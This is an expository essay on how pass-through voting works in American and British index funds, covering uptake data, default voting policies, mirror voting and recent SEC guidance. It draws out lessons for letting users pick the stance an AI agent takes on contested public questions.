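# Pass-through voting as a model for letting users choose an AI agent's stance on public questions

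## How votes in investment funds are cast and passed through

Pass-through voting lets people who invest through a pooled fund direct their share of the fund's votes at company meetings. The largest American asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, began to offer it widely after 2021, by which time their own votes on climate change and diversity had become politically contentious. It could also be a model for AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent sometimes has to take a side on a contested public question, and a user could choose that side in advance, much as a fund investor chooses a voting policy. Knowing how the fund programmes work makes it easier to judge whether the user's choice would make the agent's conduct legitimate, meaning that people have reason to accept it even when they disagree with it.

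### Who holds the vote

A share is part ownership of a company, and it normally carries a vote at the company's meetings. Shareholders traditionally elected the board of directors, ratified the choice of auditors and dealt with a handful of other matters (Fisch and Schwartz 2023, *Corporate Democracy and the Intermediary Voting Dilemma*). They now also vote on executive pay and, at some companies, on climate plans, and they can put forward their own proposals. In the United States these proposals are usually precatory, meaning they are requests that the board is free to ignore. *Defending Shareholder Democracy* (Rodrigues 2026) sorts shareholder votes into four types, one of which is precatory.

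Requests of this kind carry more weight than their legal form suggests. When shareholders asked for reforms such as yearly elections for every director, most of the large companies in the S&P 500 index complied. Even a losing proposal can have an effect. The *Staff Report on Corporate Accountability* (1980), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, observed that 5 percent support could be enough to make a company re-examine a policy. So the blocks of votes that fund investors direct can matter even when they are small.

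Few shareholders attend meetings. Most vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast their votes as instructed. Investing through a fund adds another step. An index fund holds every company in a published list, in proportion to each company's weight there. It needs no analysts to pick companies, so it is cheap, and it has drawn a great deal of retirement money. But its investors own part of the fund rather than the shares themselves, so they have no legal right to vote those shares. The fund owns the shares, and the right to vote belongs to its board, which usually delegates it to the asset manager, as Gomtsian and Gosling (2026) explain in *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and Its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship*.

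The arrangement also has a practical reason. The documents for a single meeting can exceed 100 pages, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has estimated that a person invested in 500 companies through a fund might need more than 1,000 hours to read them all. That person would do all the reading for a tiny fraction of any benefit. A manager can do it once on behalf of millions of clients, but the task is still large: BlackRock reported votes on more than 169,200 proposals at 18,300 meetings in its 2024 review. Managers therefore buy help from proxy advisers, firms that sell voting recommendations and ready-made voting policies. The two dominant firms are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

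Most of the votes in publicly traded companies are now votes that ordinary savers have given up in this way. Institutions owned less than 8.5 percent of the securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1933, and about 35 percent of the value of all outstanding stock by the end of 1979. Fisch and Schwartz put institutions' share of the voting power in publicly traded companies at roughly 71 percent. Griffin (2026) describes financial and voting rights as "routinely decoupled" today, meaning that the saver gains or loses money on the company while somebody else votes.

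### The complaint against large managers

The separation caused less trouble while shareholder votes concerned the machinery of corporate governance. Nearly all investors in a fund want it to make money, and a manager could treat voting as one more way of pursuing that. Fisch and Schwartz argue that this simplification broke down once votes turned to environmental and social questions, because there the clients disagree about ends as well as means. (They concede in a footnote that the older consensus may have been thinner than it looked, since many popular governance reforms lack good evidence that they raise a company's value.)

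BlackRock is the best-known case. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, began writing to company heads about social purpose in 2018, and by 2020 he was calling climate risk a defining factor in companies' prospects (Lund 2025, *The Past, Present, and Future of Proxy Voting Choice*). In the 2021 proxy season, BlackRock supported 35 percent of shareholder proposals, up from 17 percent the year before. It opposed 255 directors over climate concerns, up from 55, and helped a small activist hedge fund win seats on ExxonMobil's board. Its rival State Street had meanwhile campaigned for women on company boards. Republican politicians accused BlackRock of putting politics ahead of profit, and some Republican governors told state pension funds to withdraw their money. Democratic politicians and environmental activists complained that it was doing too little.

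Fisch and Schwartz's complaint is about fund managers' standing, and it would hold whichever way BlackRock had voted. How to respond to climate change is a question of public policy, they write, and fund managers "lack the legitimacy to make such choices on their own." The managers cast votes attached to other people's money, and Fisch and Schwartz see no sign that they consider how varied those people's convictions are. Lund cites a finding by Jonathon Zytnick that individual investors are polarised and that their preferences generally have no relationship to how their funds vote.

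Switching managers works for some investors who dislike how their manager votes. It works badly for index funds, which need enormous scale to stay cheap and so have clients with all kinds of views. There also isn't always a suitable manager to switch to. In *Pass-Through Voting*, Powdrill recalls being a trustee of a pension fund whose members held a clear set of views that no asset manager was ever likely to share. Because the fund invested through pooled funds, it was stuck with votes it disagreed with.

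However a fund manager handles the votes, it exercises influence, even if it abstains. In 1980, the SEC's staff noted that critics accused institutions of undue influence when they took part in corporate affairs and of neglecting their duty when they did not, and that an institution that always sided with the company's management was still exercising control.

Fisch and Schwartz, though, oppose handing the votes back. They argue that a person with a tiny stake in each of several hundred companies has neither the incentive nor the capacity to vote well, so the shares would go unvoted or be voted hastily. Executives could safely ignore shareholders when millions of scattered individuals held the votes, they add, and the rise of large institutions made executives listen. On this view, passing votes through would fix fund managers' lack of accountability but make company executives unaccountable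 again. They instead propose "informed intermediation", under which managers would keep the final decision but would have to find out what their investors think, take it into account and report publicly on how they did so.

Fisch and Schwartz direct this objection chiefly at individuals and accept that a pension fund may have good reasons to want its own votes. The objection is also strongest against a scheme in which people would have to study each question themselves. The programmes that managers later built mostly ask investors to choose a single voting policy, which greatly reduces the reading and leaves the judgement to whoever wrote the policy. In their own proposal, Fisch and Schwartz compare the manager to an elected representative who turns incomplete and contradictory preferences into considered votes. But investors do not elect a fund's manager, and a manager who has listened to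 them may still decide against most of them.

### The forms of pass-through voting

Several arrangements give investors some say over votes, and people often confuse them. The table lists the main ones, following Gomtsian and Gosling. The last three are forms of pass-through voting.

| Arrangement | What the investor does | Hold over the votes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Votes directly, or delegates voting to the manager on agreed terms | Full, because the investor has an ownership interest in the shares | Mainly large institutions |
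| Expression of wish | Tells the manager of a pooled fund what it would prefer | None | Investors whose manager invites it |
| Policy menu | Picks one voting policy from a list | The manager applies the policy to the investor's proportion of the fund | Institutions and, in some funds, individuals |
| Custom policy | Supplies a policy of its own or one it has bought | As with the menu | Institutions |
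| Instructions on single ballot items | Leaves most votes to the manager or a policy and directs selected ones | The manager normally complies but may refuse | Institutions |

Pass-through voting does not include separate accounts, because the manager handles each client's shares apart from everyone else's and there is nothing to pass through. It also excludes an expression of wish, which is effectively a survey, because the manager can read the answers and still vote as before.

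The menu is the most common form and the only one that individuals can use. A voting policy is a written set of rules for how to vote on recurring kinds of proposal. BlackRock lists sixteen policies from outside firms (seven from ISS, seven from Glass Lewis and two from a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones). They include Catholic policies, a climate policy, policies for trade-union pension funds and one that follows the recommendations of each company's board. Individuals have had a shorter list than institutions. Managers limit individuals to ready-made policies partly for legal reasons. A manager owes a duty to the fund as a whole, usually to maximise its returns, and can check a fixed list against that duty far more easily than it can check instructions written by a million people.

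Instructions on single items suit a pension fund with a few strong views. Gomtsian and Gosling describe one such fund that follows its manager on most questions but departs from it on around 90 to 100 items a year. The manager has the right to refuse an instruction, although none of the people they interviewed could remember a refusal.

### From a selection to a vote

In State Street's menu programme, an outside service identifies the eligible individuals and sends them a link to the list of policies. In BlackRock's, individuals enrolled in the first trial by completing a survey, while institutions amend their contract with the firm. An investor who picks a policy gives a standing instruction, which governs later votes until the investor withdraws it, so the investor is not asked again before each meeting.

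The manager then has to work out how much of the fund each policy covers. This is difficult because ownership records may be scattered among brokers, custodians (the banks that hold securities for others) and the agents who keep the fund's register. Financial technology firms such as Tumelo and iconik sell services that piece these records together. Once the totals are known, each policy determines a vote for or against every item on the ballot, and the manager enters the split on an electronic voting platform. These platforms belong to ISS, Glass Lewis and Broadridge (a company that processes shareholder votes), so a proxy adviser may supply both the policy and the platform for casting the votes. The votes then pass through one or, often, several custodians before reaching the company.

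Each custodian sets its own deadline, and an early one may force a pension fund to give its manager instructions on a single item before it knows how the manager intends to vote. Some managers do not reveal their intentions at any point, because they fear breaking rules against investors secretly acting together. In countries that do not allow a fund to split its votes, the manager cannot pass them through. Managers can also override a chosen policy. State Street reserves the right to do so in unusual cases, for instance if international sanctions forbid the vote or if ISS has a conflict of interest.

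Suppose a fund holds 1,000,000 shares in a company, with one vote each. Investors who own 2 percent of the fund's assets choose a board-aligned voting policy, and investors who own another 2 percent choose an environmental and social one. The manager casts 20,000 votes under each of these policies. The other investors make no choice, so the manager casts the remaining 960,000 votes under its own policy.

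Suppose the company now faces a request like one that ExxonMobil's shareholders considered, for a report on how the move away from fossil fuels affects workers and communities where plants close. According to Lund, BlackRock's own policy and the board-aligned policy both opposed that request, while the Catholic policy, the socially responsible policy and the standard Glass Lewis policy supported it. If the manager and the policies take the same sides in the example, the fund casts 980,000 votes against the request and 20,000 in favour, instead of the 1,000,000 against it would have cast without the programme. If the manager had been in favour, the fund would have cast 980,000 votes for and 20,000 against. The fund's majority shrinks from 1,000,000 to 960,000 whichever side the manager takes, because the two groups of choosers cancel each other out. On an uncontroversial item, such as reappointing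 the auditor, both policies would probably agree with the manager and nothing would change.

Pass-through voting gives investors a voice in proportion to the money they have invested, as share voting does. A person with $10,000 in a $10 billion fund would direct one of the fund's million votes, and a pension fund with $100 million in the same fund would direct 10,000. When managers speak of democracy in describing pass-through voting, they do not mean one person, one vote.

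### How the programmes came about

The idea of pass-through voting predates the technology now used for it. In April 1977 the SEC opened a broad review of shareholders' part in corporate affairs and asked whether fund managers should have to poll their investors or pass votes through to them. Almost everyone who replied opposed the idea, saying that it would be technically difficult and that investors would not be interested. In 1980 the SEC staff reported "little sentiment favoring pass through voting", recommended only that the Commission monitor studies under way elsewhere, and doubted that it had the authority to go further.

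British fund managers offered some clients a similar service without advertising it. One person whom Gomtsian and Gosling interviewed had helped to provide it as early as 1996. Important clients learned by email how the manager planned to vote and could ask for their own portion to be voted the other way, which the industry calls splitting the vote. In 2016, when a body of British pension trustees demanded the same option for pooled funds in general, managers cited legal barriers and logistical cost, although some had been splitting votes by hand for years.

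American managers were not keen either. Lund had proposed legally requiring index funds to pass through votes on non-routine matters. She thought that index funds had too little financial incentive to vote with care, since any improvement they brought about at a company would also benefit every rival fund tracking the same index. Legitimacy had little to do with her reasoning at the time. The head of Vanguard, the second of the three big index managers, called the proposal "irresponsible and ill-informed". Paul Schott Stevens, then president of the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, wrote that compulsory pass-through voting would be "a giant step in the wrong direction".

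Between 2021 and 2023, several large fund managers began offering pass-through voting. BlackRock announced its programme in October 2021 and opened it to certain institutions in January 2022. In May 2022 a group of conservative senators introduced the INDEX Act, which would have forced managers of index funds to pass votes through, and in June BlackRock widened its programme. The bill did not become law. State Street announced a programme in December 2022, and Vanguard began a trial for individual investors early in 2023. Legal & General Investment Management became the first British manager with a formal programme in September 2023. By June 2026 clients with about $923 billion in BlackRock's index funds and accounts were using its programme.

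Managers mostly attribute the change to client demand. Those Gomtsian and Gosling interviewed said so repeatedly, and managers without a programme said they had none because there was no demand. Some of this demand is easy to document. The University of London's pension scheme held some shares in separate accounts, which followed an outside adviser's voting policy, and others in Legal & General's index funds, which followed the manager's. As a result, it could end up voting both ways at the same company. Pass-through voting let it apply one policy to all its shares.

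The other explanation is that managers wanted relief from political attack. A manager that has given away a vote cannot easily be blamed for it, and a voluntary scheme may forestall a compulsory one. The dates lend this some support. The first announcement came a few months after BlackRock's most assertive voting season, and the June 2022 expansion came a month after the senators' bill, though the bill cannot explain the original programme, which preceded it. Over the same period, the three big index managers sharply cut their support for environmental and social proposals, which is consistent with this explanation because it would also have reduced their exposure to attack. Several interviewees acknowledged, some only indirectly, that politics had played a part.

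The two accounts are hard to separate because some of the attackers were clients. A state pension fund that withdraws its money over climate votes is making both a political protest and a commercial demand. Still, demand alone does not explain why the three firms that had been most hostile or indifferent to pass-through voting adopted it together, when many smaller managers considered their own clients and decided they could do without it. The benefit to the largest firms is fairly clear from the interviews. Two managers with programmes remarked that it is harder to accuse a firm of imposing its views once its clients have expressly chosen the firm's own policy or have not taken the chance to leave it.

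## How many people make a choice

How well that defence works depends on how many clients have taken up the offer. The usual measure is uptake, the share of eligible people who have made an active choice, or the share of eligible assets covered by one. Uptake includes people who pick the manager's own voting policy from the menu but not people who ignore the menu, even though the manager votes the same way for both groups.

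### Vanguard's record

Vanguard publishes the fullest figures and runs what it describes as the world's largest programme for individual investors. The table's counts for 2023 to 2025 come from its annual report on the programme (Vanguard, 2025). The 2026 counts come from the results it released in September (Vanguard, 2026), except for the number of eligible investors, which it gave when it added funds in February (Vanguard, 2026). The percentages are calculated from these counts.

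| Year | Eligible investors | Choosers | Uptake by headcount | Eligible assets | Assets with a choice | Uptake by assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% | $35 billion | $0.63 billion | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% | $147 billion | $2 billion | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% | $264 billion | $9 billion | 3.4% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% | $4 trillion | $151 billion | 3.8% |

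Roughly 2 percent of eligible people have made a choice in each year of the programme. Vanguard's headline for 2026 accurately reported a more than sixfold rise in participation, but the number of eligible investors rose about five and a half times over the same period, so nearly all of the growth came from offering the menu to more people. Similarly, participating assets rose seventeenfold while eligible assets rose fifteenfold.

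Vanguard keeps adding funds, so participating assets have to be compared with the assets eligible at the time. Its 2025 report gives $9 billion of participating assets and also says the programme now covers $1 trillion and nearly 10 million investors. But four large funds joined around August 2025, after the count of choosers ended, so the $9 billion should be compared with the earlier $264 billion. For 2024, the report gives $2 billion of $147 billion in its main chart and $3 billion of $132 billion in its summary, which puts uptake by assets between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. In the 2026 row, the 22 million investors figure dates from February and the $4 trillion from July. The mismatch is probably small, since Vanguard's programme page gives nearly 22 million investors and nearly $4 trillion together.

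A flat 2 percent might still be compatible with slow growth among people who have had the menu for some time, since each expansion brings in millions who have only just heard of it. The figures for single funds give little support to this idea. Brav, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, worked out uptake from the votes that Vanguard disclosed between July 2024 and June 2025. They put it at 2.8 percent of assets overall, a little below Vanguard's figure, probably because their snapshot is slightly earlier. The lowest rate, 1.1 percent, was in the Russell 1000 Index Fund, which had been in the programme since 2023. The highest, 5.1 percent, was in a tax-managed fund that had joined only in 2025. Weighted by size, the three funds from 2023 had uptake of about 2.6 percent and the three newcomers about 2.9 percent. (The newcomers had some help, because investors with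 Vanguard accounts can choose in advance for funds that have yet to join.)

Vanguard itself reports a much higher participation rate for 2025, 9 percent. That figure covers only assets held directly in its own brokerage accounts, where clients with about $6 billion out of $63 billion had made a choice. Most investors hold Vanguard's funds through other firms. Subtracting the direct accounts from the totals leaves about $3 billion out of $201 billion, or 1.5 percent, for everyone else.

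Convenience probably explains part of the difference. Direct clients can pick a policy inside the account they already use, while the others have to go through a separate voting website or a link that their broker sends them. Direct clients may also pay more attention to their investments. The gap is narrower when measured by headcount. Vanguard found that direct clients were only twice as likely to take part as eligible investors in general, which would make their rate about 4 percent.

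Choosing a policy has since become easier. Broadridge (2026) announced in March that investors voting shares they own directly on its ProxyVote website could choose a policy for their funds immediately afterwards. Vanguard was the first manager to use the feature. Tens of millions of people visit ProxyVote and Broadridge's related services each year. The share of investors who chose a policy rose only from 2.1 to 2.3 percent that year, but the feature had been available for just a few months when Vanguard published its results.

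### The other large managers

Uptake at BlackRock is far higher. At the end of June 2026, $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion in eligible assets, or 23 percent, was in its programme. Brav and colleagues give an earlier count of $812 billion out of $3.65 trillion, which is 22 percent. Most participants are institutions, which can have staff to read voting policies and enough shares to make the reading worthwhile.

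However, the 23 percent is an imprecise measure of pass-through voting. It counts separate accounts, which fall outside pass-through voting and would raise the rate. The eligible assets also include those of individuals, who probably choose less often, which would lower the rate. More than half of BlackRock's $8.79 trillion in index equity assets is not eligible, so participants account for only about a tenth of the total.

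BlackRock's data on individuals is much more limited. *BlackRock has expanded Proxy Voting Choice* (Abdel Majeid and Aguirre, 2024) announced a trial in February 2024 for more than three million shareholder accounts in one large fund that tracks the S&P 500. The trial has since become a standing programme, but BlackRock's programme page gives only a combined total for institutions and individuals, so its 23 percent figure doesn't show how readily individuals choose.

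State Street Global Advisors reported the two groups separately for the first quarter of 2025. More than 60 institutional clients, with about 12 percent of eligible institutional assets, had opted in. More than 25,000 individual and other holders of its American funds had also opted in, but State Street did not give the number eligible, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with Vanguard's 2 percent. It also counted more than 146,000 investors as "subscribed" to a trial for some of its Irish funds, but did not say how many had picked a policy.

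State Street Investment Management's *Stewardship report 2025* (2026) states that the programme covers over 80 percent of the eligible index equity assets that the firm manages. This is the share of assets for which investors are offered a choice, so it does not measure uptake. A fund can be fully covered even if none of its investors has chosen anything.

### An experiment with automatic enrolment

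Few people take up an offer that requires them to enrol, so one remedy is to enrol everybody. In November 2021 interactive investor, a large British platform on which private investors buy shares and funds, did this with its online voting service. Customers had previously had to opt in. Now they were enrolled unless they opted out, though they still had to cast their own votes. This was not pass-through voting, because customers were voting at companies whose shares they held through the platform, but it shows how people respond when they no longer have to enrol.

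Interactive investor reported that the number of votes rose from 162,673 in 2021 to 210,801 in 2022, while the share of available votes that customers used fell from 13.6 to 7.8 percent. It attributed the drop to voting no longer being confined to customers "with a more natural inclination to do so." The percentages imply that available votes grew from about 1.2 million to 2.7 million. If the earlier voters cast the same number of votes as before, the newly enrolled customers used about 3 percent of the votes they had gained.

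Even that may overstate the effect of automatic enrolment. The platform credits it with the 30 percent rise, but the number of votes had more than doubled the year before, almost entirely without it. Enrolled customers also still had to make a new decision for every meeting. Investors choosing from a fund's menu decide once and the choice stands for years, which should be less of a burden, but very few of Vanguard's investors have made a choice.

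### Who the chooser is

Many people whose votes now follow a chosen policy did not choose it themselves. In the United States, a retirement plan has a sponsor, usually the employer, which decides what funds the plan offers. A sponsor that joins Vanguard's programme selects a voting policy for the eligible funds in its plan. In 2025, participating sponsors represented over 100,000 plan members, according to Vanguard. By September 2026, nearly 80 sponsors were taking part, representing more than one million members.

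Those members outnumber the 507,000 choosers by about two to one, so Vanguard cannot be counting each of them as a chooser. But some of the $151 billion may well be money for which an intermediary chose, since Vanguard (2026) attributed the growth in early 2026 particularly to plan sponsors and state education savings plans. Financial advisers can also choose for their clients, so some of the 507,000 may not have made the choice themselves. In Britain and Ireland the programme is open only to professional investors. Investment International's *Vanguard adds Ireland-domiciled funds to shareholder voting programme* reports that these investors decide how their clients' share of a fund votes.

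There are reasonable grounds for letting a sponsor choose, since it already selects the funds, has staff or advisers who can read the policies, and may owe its members a legal duty of care. But an employer with 10,000 plan members may know as little about their convictions as a large asset manager knows about its investors'. If the employer chooses instead of the asset manager, the individual member still doesn't choose, though perhaps has the small advantage that an employer is easier to reach.

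The same would happen with AI agents at work. Suppose an agent's provider lets each customer choose a social setting, which fixes how the agent acts where a contested public interest is at stake. An employer that buys agents for 10,000 staff would probably make that choice once for all of them. The provider could then report 10,000 users with an actively chosen setting, though only one manager in the purchasing department might have made the choice. Anyone reporting uptake for agents would need to count the people who chose a setting separately from the people whose agents use it.

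### Interest, indifference and trust

Many more people express interest in choosing than do so. Galloway (2025), in *Survey Highlights Strong Investor Interest in Proxy Voting Choice*, reports on a poll by the research firm Ipsos for Vanguard, conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2025. In the poll, 57 percent of investors said they would take part in a programme that let them influence how their manager votes, and 8 percent said they definitely would not. If the programme were offered through an employer's retirement plan, 66 percent said they would take part. About 2 percent of Vanguard's eligible investors actually took part that year.

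Some of this gap comes from the poll. It questioned 1,347 American adults and classed 1,010 of them as investors, counting anyone with a high-yield savings account, so many may have owned no index fund. Saying yes to a pollster also takes little effort, and people who have just answered several questions about voting are thinking about it in a way that most savers never do. The 66 percent figure has another problem, because in an employer's plan the sponsor may make the selection, leaving the member nothing to do.

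Even if only a quarter as many people were interested as the poll found, most of them would still not have acted. Brav and colleagues call investors "rationally apathetic", particularly individuals who hold mutual funds, and argue that a menu eases the problem without removing it. Fisch and Schwartz's point about tiny stakes applies here too.

BlackRock offers a more flattering interpretation, describing leaving the votes with its own stewardship team as "itself a choice and a deliberate decision by the client". On this reading, low uptake is a sign of trust. Clients are content for the professional they hired to manage their money to vote as well, so they have no reason to fill in a form.

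For individuals, the evidence is mostly against BlackRock's reading. Only 47 percent of the investors in Vanguard's poll, and 36 percent of those aged 44 or younger, knew that managers cast votes for their funds. People who didn't know this can still trust their manager in general, but they can't have made a deliberate decision about the votes. Trust also doesn't easily explain the behavior of Vanguard's direct clients. They chose Vanguard as both their broker and their fund manager, so they presumably trust it at least as much as other investors do, yet they were the most likely to make a selection.

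Vanguard's ESG U.S. Stock ETF is a stronger test because it screens companies on environmental, social and governance grounds, and its investors have presumably thought about these issues. According to Brav and colleagues, Vanguard routinely votes against shareholder proposals on environmental and social questions, so investors who knew and cared about this would have good reason to choose a different voting policy. Investors made an active choice for only 4.9 percent of the fund's assets, and for four-fifths of that money they chose the policy most favourable to such proposals. Some of the other investors may care which companies they own and not how the shares are voted, but it is very unlikely that nearly all of them studied Vanguard's voting record and approved of it.

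Among institutions, trust is a better explanation than ignorance for leaving the voting to the fund manager. According to BlackRock's own account of its voting, clients with more than three quarters of its public equity assets leave the voting to its standard policies. Not every client was eligible to choose, and some are presumably avoiding the extra work or expense. But ignorance can't explain much of this, because institutional clients have had the option since 2022 and many have advisers whose job includes knowing about it.

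Some clients showed trust in the manager by actively choosing its own voting policy. At Vanguard in 2026, they held 28 percent of the assets for which clients had chosen a policy, or about 1 percent of all eligible assets. Clients chose a different policy for another 3 percent or so. The preferences of clients holding the remaining 96 percent are unknown and can't be inferred from those of the choosers, because people who dislike how the manager votes have more reason to choose a policy than people who are satisfied.

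### What this suggests for AI agents

Users of AI systems can already change some settings, for example by writing custom instructions, picking a personality or selecting a model by hand. How often they do so would be weak evidence of how many would change a social setting. Users who find an assistant too chatty see the problem in every reply and benefit as soon as they change it, but if their agent takes one side of a public question while booking travel or choosing suppliers, they may never notice that the question came up. In that respect, a social setting is more like a fund's votes, which most investors do not know about, than a choice of tone.

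There are reasons to expect higher uptake with agents than with funds. A fund investor's choice is one among millions, whereas a user's setting would govern everything their own agent does, so the apathy that Brav and colleagues describe would be less rational. People also deal with an agent far more often than with an index fund, and the agent could ask them to choose when a decision is pending. Broadridge's change to ProxyVote similarly offers the menu to people who are already voting.

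It isn't clear how much these differences would matter. If a provider had 100 million users, about 2.3 million would make a choice at Vanguard's 2026 rate, and 23 million would at ten times that rate. Either way, most agents would act on a setting their users had not chosen.

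## Who decides for people who do not choose

Few of Vanguard's investors choose a policy, so whoever sets the default controls about 96 percent of the votes its programme covers. The three big managers all use their own voting policy as the default. A manager could instead cast no vote, follow the recommendation of each company's board, or use mirror voting, which means casting the votes in the same proportions as some other group.

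### How the default changes a result

Suppose a company has 10,000,000 shares with one vote each, and a fund holds 1,000,000 of them. Investors with 4 percent of the fund have chosen a voting policy, so their choices cover 40,000 shares. The company's board opposes a shareholder proposal. Under the investors' chosen policies, 10,000 of those shares are voted for the proposal and 30,000 against. All the shareholders outside the fund vote, and 52 percent of their 9,000,000 votes are in favour. The table gives the result for each way of handling the fund's other 960,000 shares.

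| Default for the 960,000 shares | Votes in favour | Votes against | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's policy, if it favours the proposal | 5,650,000 | 4,350,000 | 56.5% | Passes |
| Manager's policy, if it opposes the proposal | 4,690,000 | 5,310,000 | 46.9% | Fails |
| Board's recommendation | 4,690,000 | 5,310,000 | 46.9% | Fails |
| No vote | 4,690,000 | 4,350,000 | 51.9% | Passes |
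| Copy the shareholders outside the fund | 5,189,200 | 4,810,800 | 51.9% | Passes |
| Copy the fund's own choosers | 4,930,000 | 5,070,000 | 49.3% | Fails |

Support varies by nearly ten percentage points across the rows, even though no investor changes their mind. The choosers have far less effect. Under any default except the last, support would be about 0.4 points higher if all of them backed the proposal than if all of them opposed it.

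An advantage of the manager's policy is that the manager owes a duty to the fund and has staff to study the question. But it barely addresses Fisch and Schwartz's complaint about the manager's standing. A board-aligned default is harder to defend, because shareholders vote partly to check the board, and the board would gain the votes of people who had never expressed confidence in it.

Casting no vote still affects the result by giving the other shareholders a larger part of the total. It can also defeat a proposal, because a meeting needs a quorum (a minimum number of shares represented) and some decisions require a majority of all existing shares, not just of the votes cast. Under that majority rule, the proposal in the example fails if the 960,000 shares go unvoted, since the 4,690,000 votes in favor are less than half of the 10,000,000 shares. It passes if the 960,000 votes copy those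 of the outside shareholders.

### Two kinds of mirror voting

People use the term "mirror voting" for both of the last two rows, but their effects are very different. If the whole fund copied the outside shareholders, it would cast 520,000 votes in favour and 480,000 against, and support would stay at exactly 52 percent. If it copied its own choosers, the holders of 40,000 shares (0.4 percent of the company) would decide the votes of 1,000,000 shares (10 percent), 25 times as many as they hold.

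Each chooser's influence is multiplied by 1 divided by the share of assets whose holders choose, so it grows as uptake falls. At BlackRock's uptake of 23 percent, the multiplier would be about 4. In the example, choosers who all opposed a proposal could defeat it even if 55 percent of the outside votes were in favour.

Copying the choosers has the advantage that they are the only investors whose views the manager knows. A random sample of 4 percent of a fund's millions of investors would make an excellent poll, but the choosers select themselves and their votes are weighted by money. A pension fund among them that owned 2 percent of the fund would hold half of the choosers' assets and so decide half of the fund's votes. Campaigners would also have a strong reason to enrol sympathetic investors, since each share they signed up would determine how 24 others were voted.

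Copying the outside shareholders avoids this by giving the fund's silent investors no voice. It is neutral in that it leaves the percentages unchanged, but it still gives more weight to every shareholder outside the fund, including founders, executives and hedge funds. In the example, each outside vote counts as 1.11 votes. Invesco, an American fund manager that offers mirror voting as an option, copies the votes recorded in Broadridge's network the day before the meeting, which may differ from the final tally. When it cannot reasonably copy them, as in a contested election of directors, it does not vote the shares.

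The distinction became important in November 2025, when the White House was considering limits on how index-fund managers vote. *White House Explores Rules That Would Upend Shareholder Voting* (Pitcher and Glazer, 2025) reported that one idea would have required managers to mirror the clients who choose to vote. Two days later, *Trump weighs order to curb power of proxy advisors* (Semafor, 2025) reported that managers would have to vote in the same proportions as other investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold roughly 30 percent or more of many of the largest American companies. If clients with 4 percent of the assets at each manager chose to vote, their 1.2 percent stake in such a company would steer 30 percent of its votes under the first version. Under Semafor's version, those clients would gain no extra influence.

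President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to increase their oversight of ISS and Glass Lewis (Morrison Foerster, *White House Issues Executive Order on Proxy Advisory Firm Oversight*).

### What the SEC now permits

Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, has since encouraged managers to consider defaults that take them out of the decision. Giving his own views in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, he questioned whether index funds need to take positions at all, since their task is only to match an index (Daly, 2026). He accepted that some funds might want a "neutral (or neutral-ish) voting policy" so that meetings reach a quorum. He also welcomed pass-through programmes, provided that investors get enough options and a clear account of how each option would vote.

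Daly said that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default, and that everybody knows how much effort it takes to override a default. Clients pay these professionals to exercise judgement. Ordinary savers, who have far less at stake in each vote, would probably not override defaults more readily.

On 2 December 2026 the SEC (2026) issued guidance that adopted much of this position. A manager and its client may agree that the manager will abstain, use mirror voting, pass the votes through or not vote at all. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described the kind of mirror voting that follows the other shareholders and so leaves the percentages unchanged. K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) adds that managers of passive funds may limit their voting to large matters such as mergers, and that any arrangement needs full disclosure and the client's informed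 consent.

The guidance permits these defaults but doesn't require any of them. Consent is needed, but not from each saver. A fund manager's client is legally the fund, and the fund's board acts for it, so a board could switch millions of investors from the manager's voting policy to no vote without any action on their part. Most would probably not notice, since fewer than half of the investors in Vanguard's poll knew that managers voted for their funds.

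Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) places the guidance within the Trump administration's campaign against environmental and social activism by shareholders. But the guidance could help or hurt company executives. Pitcher and Glazer note that index managers tend to vote with management, and the activist investor Carl Icahn complains that they have made it impossible to win fights for control of a board. If index managers stopped voting, executives would face less opposition on climate questions but lose some dependable support on nearly everything else.

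### Instructions that can point only one way

People who own shares directly have a different default. If they ignore the ballot, their shares usually go unvoted. ExxonMobil reported in *Your shares, your say* (2025) that individuals held nearly 40 percent of its shares but only one in four of them voted. It proposed letting them give a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends.

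On 15 September 2025 SEC staff told ExxonMobil that they would not recommend enforcement action against the plan. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025) explains how it works. Shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, either on every matter or on everything except contested director elections and major transactions such as mergers. Their shares count as voted on the day the company files its final meeting documents. Shareholders still receive those documents, can override the instruction by voting in the ordinary way, and can leave the programme at any time. They actively choose to enrol, but afterwards the board's recommendation is their default at every meeting.

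More than 100,000 shareholders, who together held over 3 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, had enrolled in its retail voting programme by 1 March 2026, according to *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (Wilson, 2026). That is roughly 8 percent of the shares that individuals hold.

ExxonMobil defends the standing voting instruction as convenient and fair. It calculated that studying every ballot item at the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 index, at five minutes an item, would take a year of full-time work. An ExxonMobil shareholder only has to read ExxonMobil's ballot, however, which would take about an hour for a dozen items at that speed. The company also argued that institutions already have services that vote for them, and that the activist group As You Sow runs one for individuals who favour progressive causes.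 In the company's view, the instruction would mostly reflect what shareholders think anyway, since by its figures 90 percent of individual investors supported the board's recommendations over the previous five years (BCLP, *SEC staff authorizes use of standing voting instructions by retail shareholders*, 2025).

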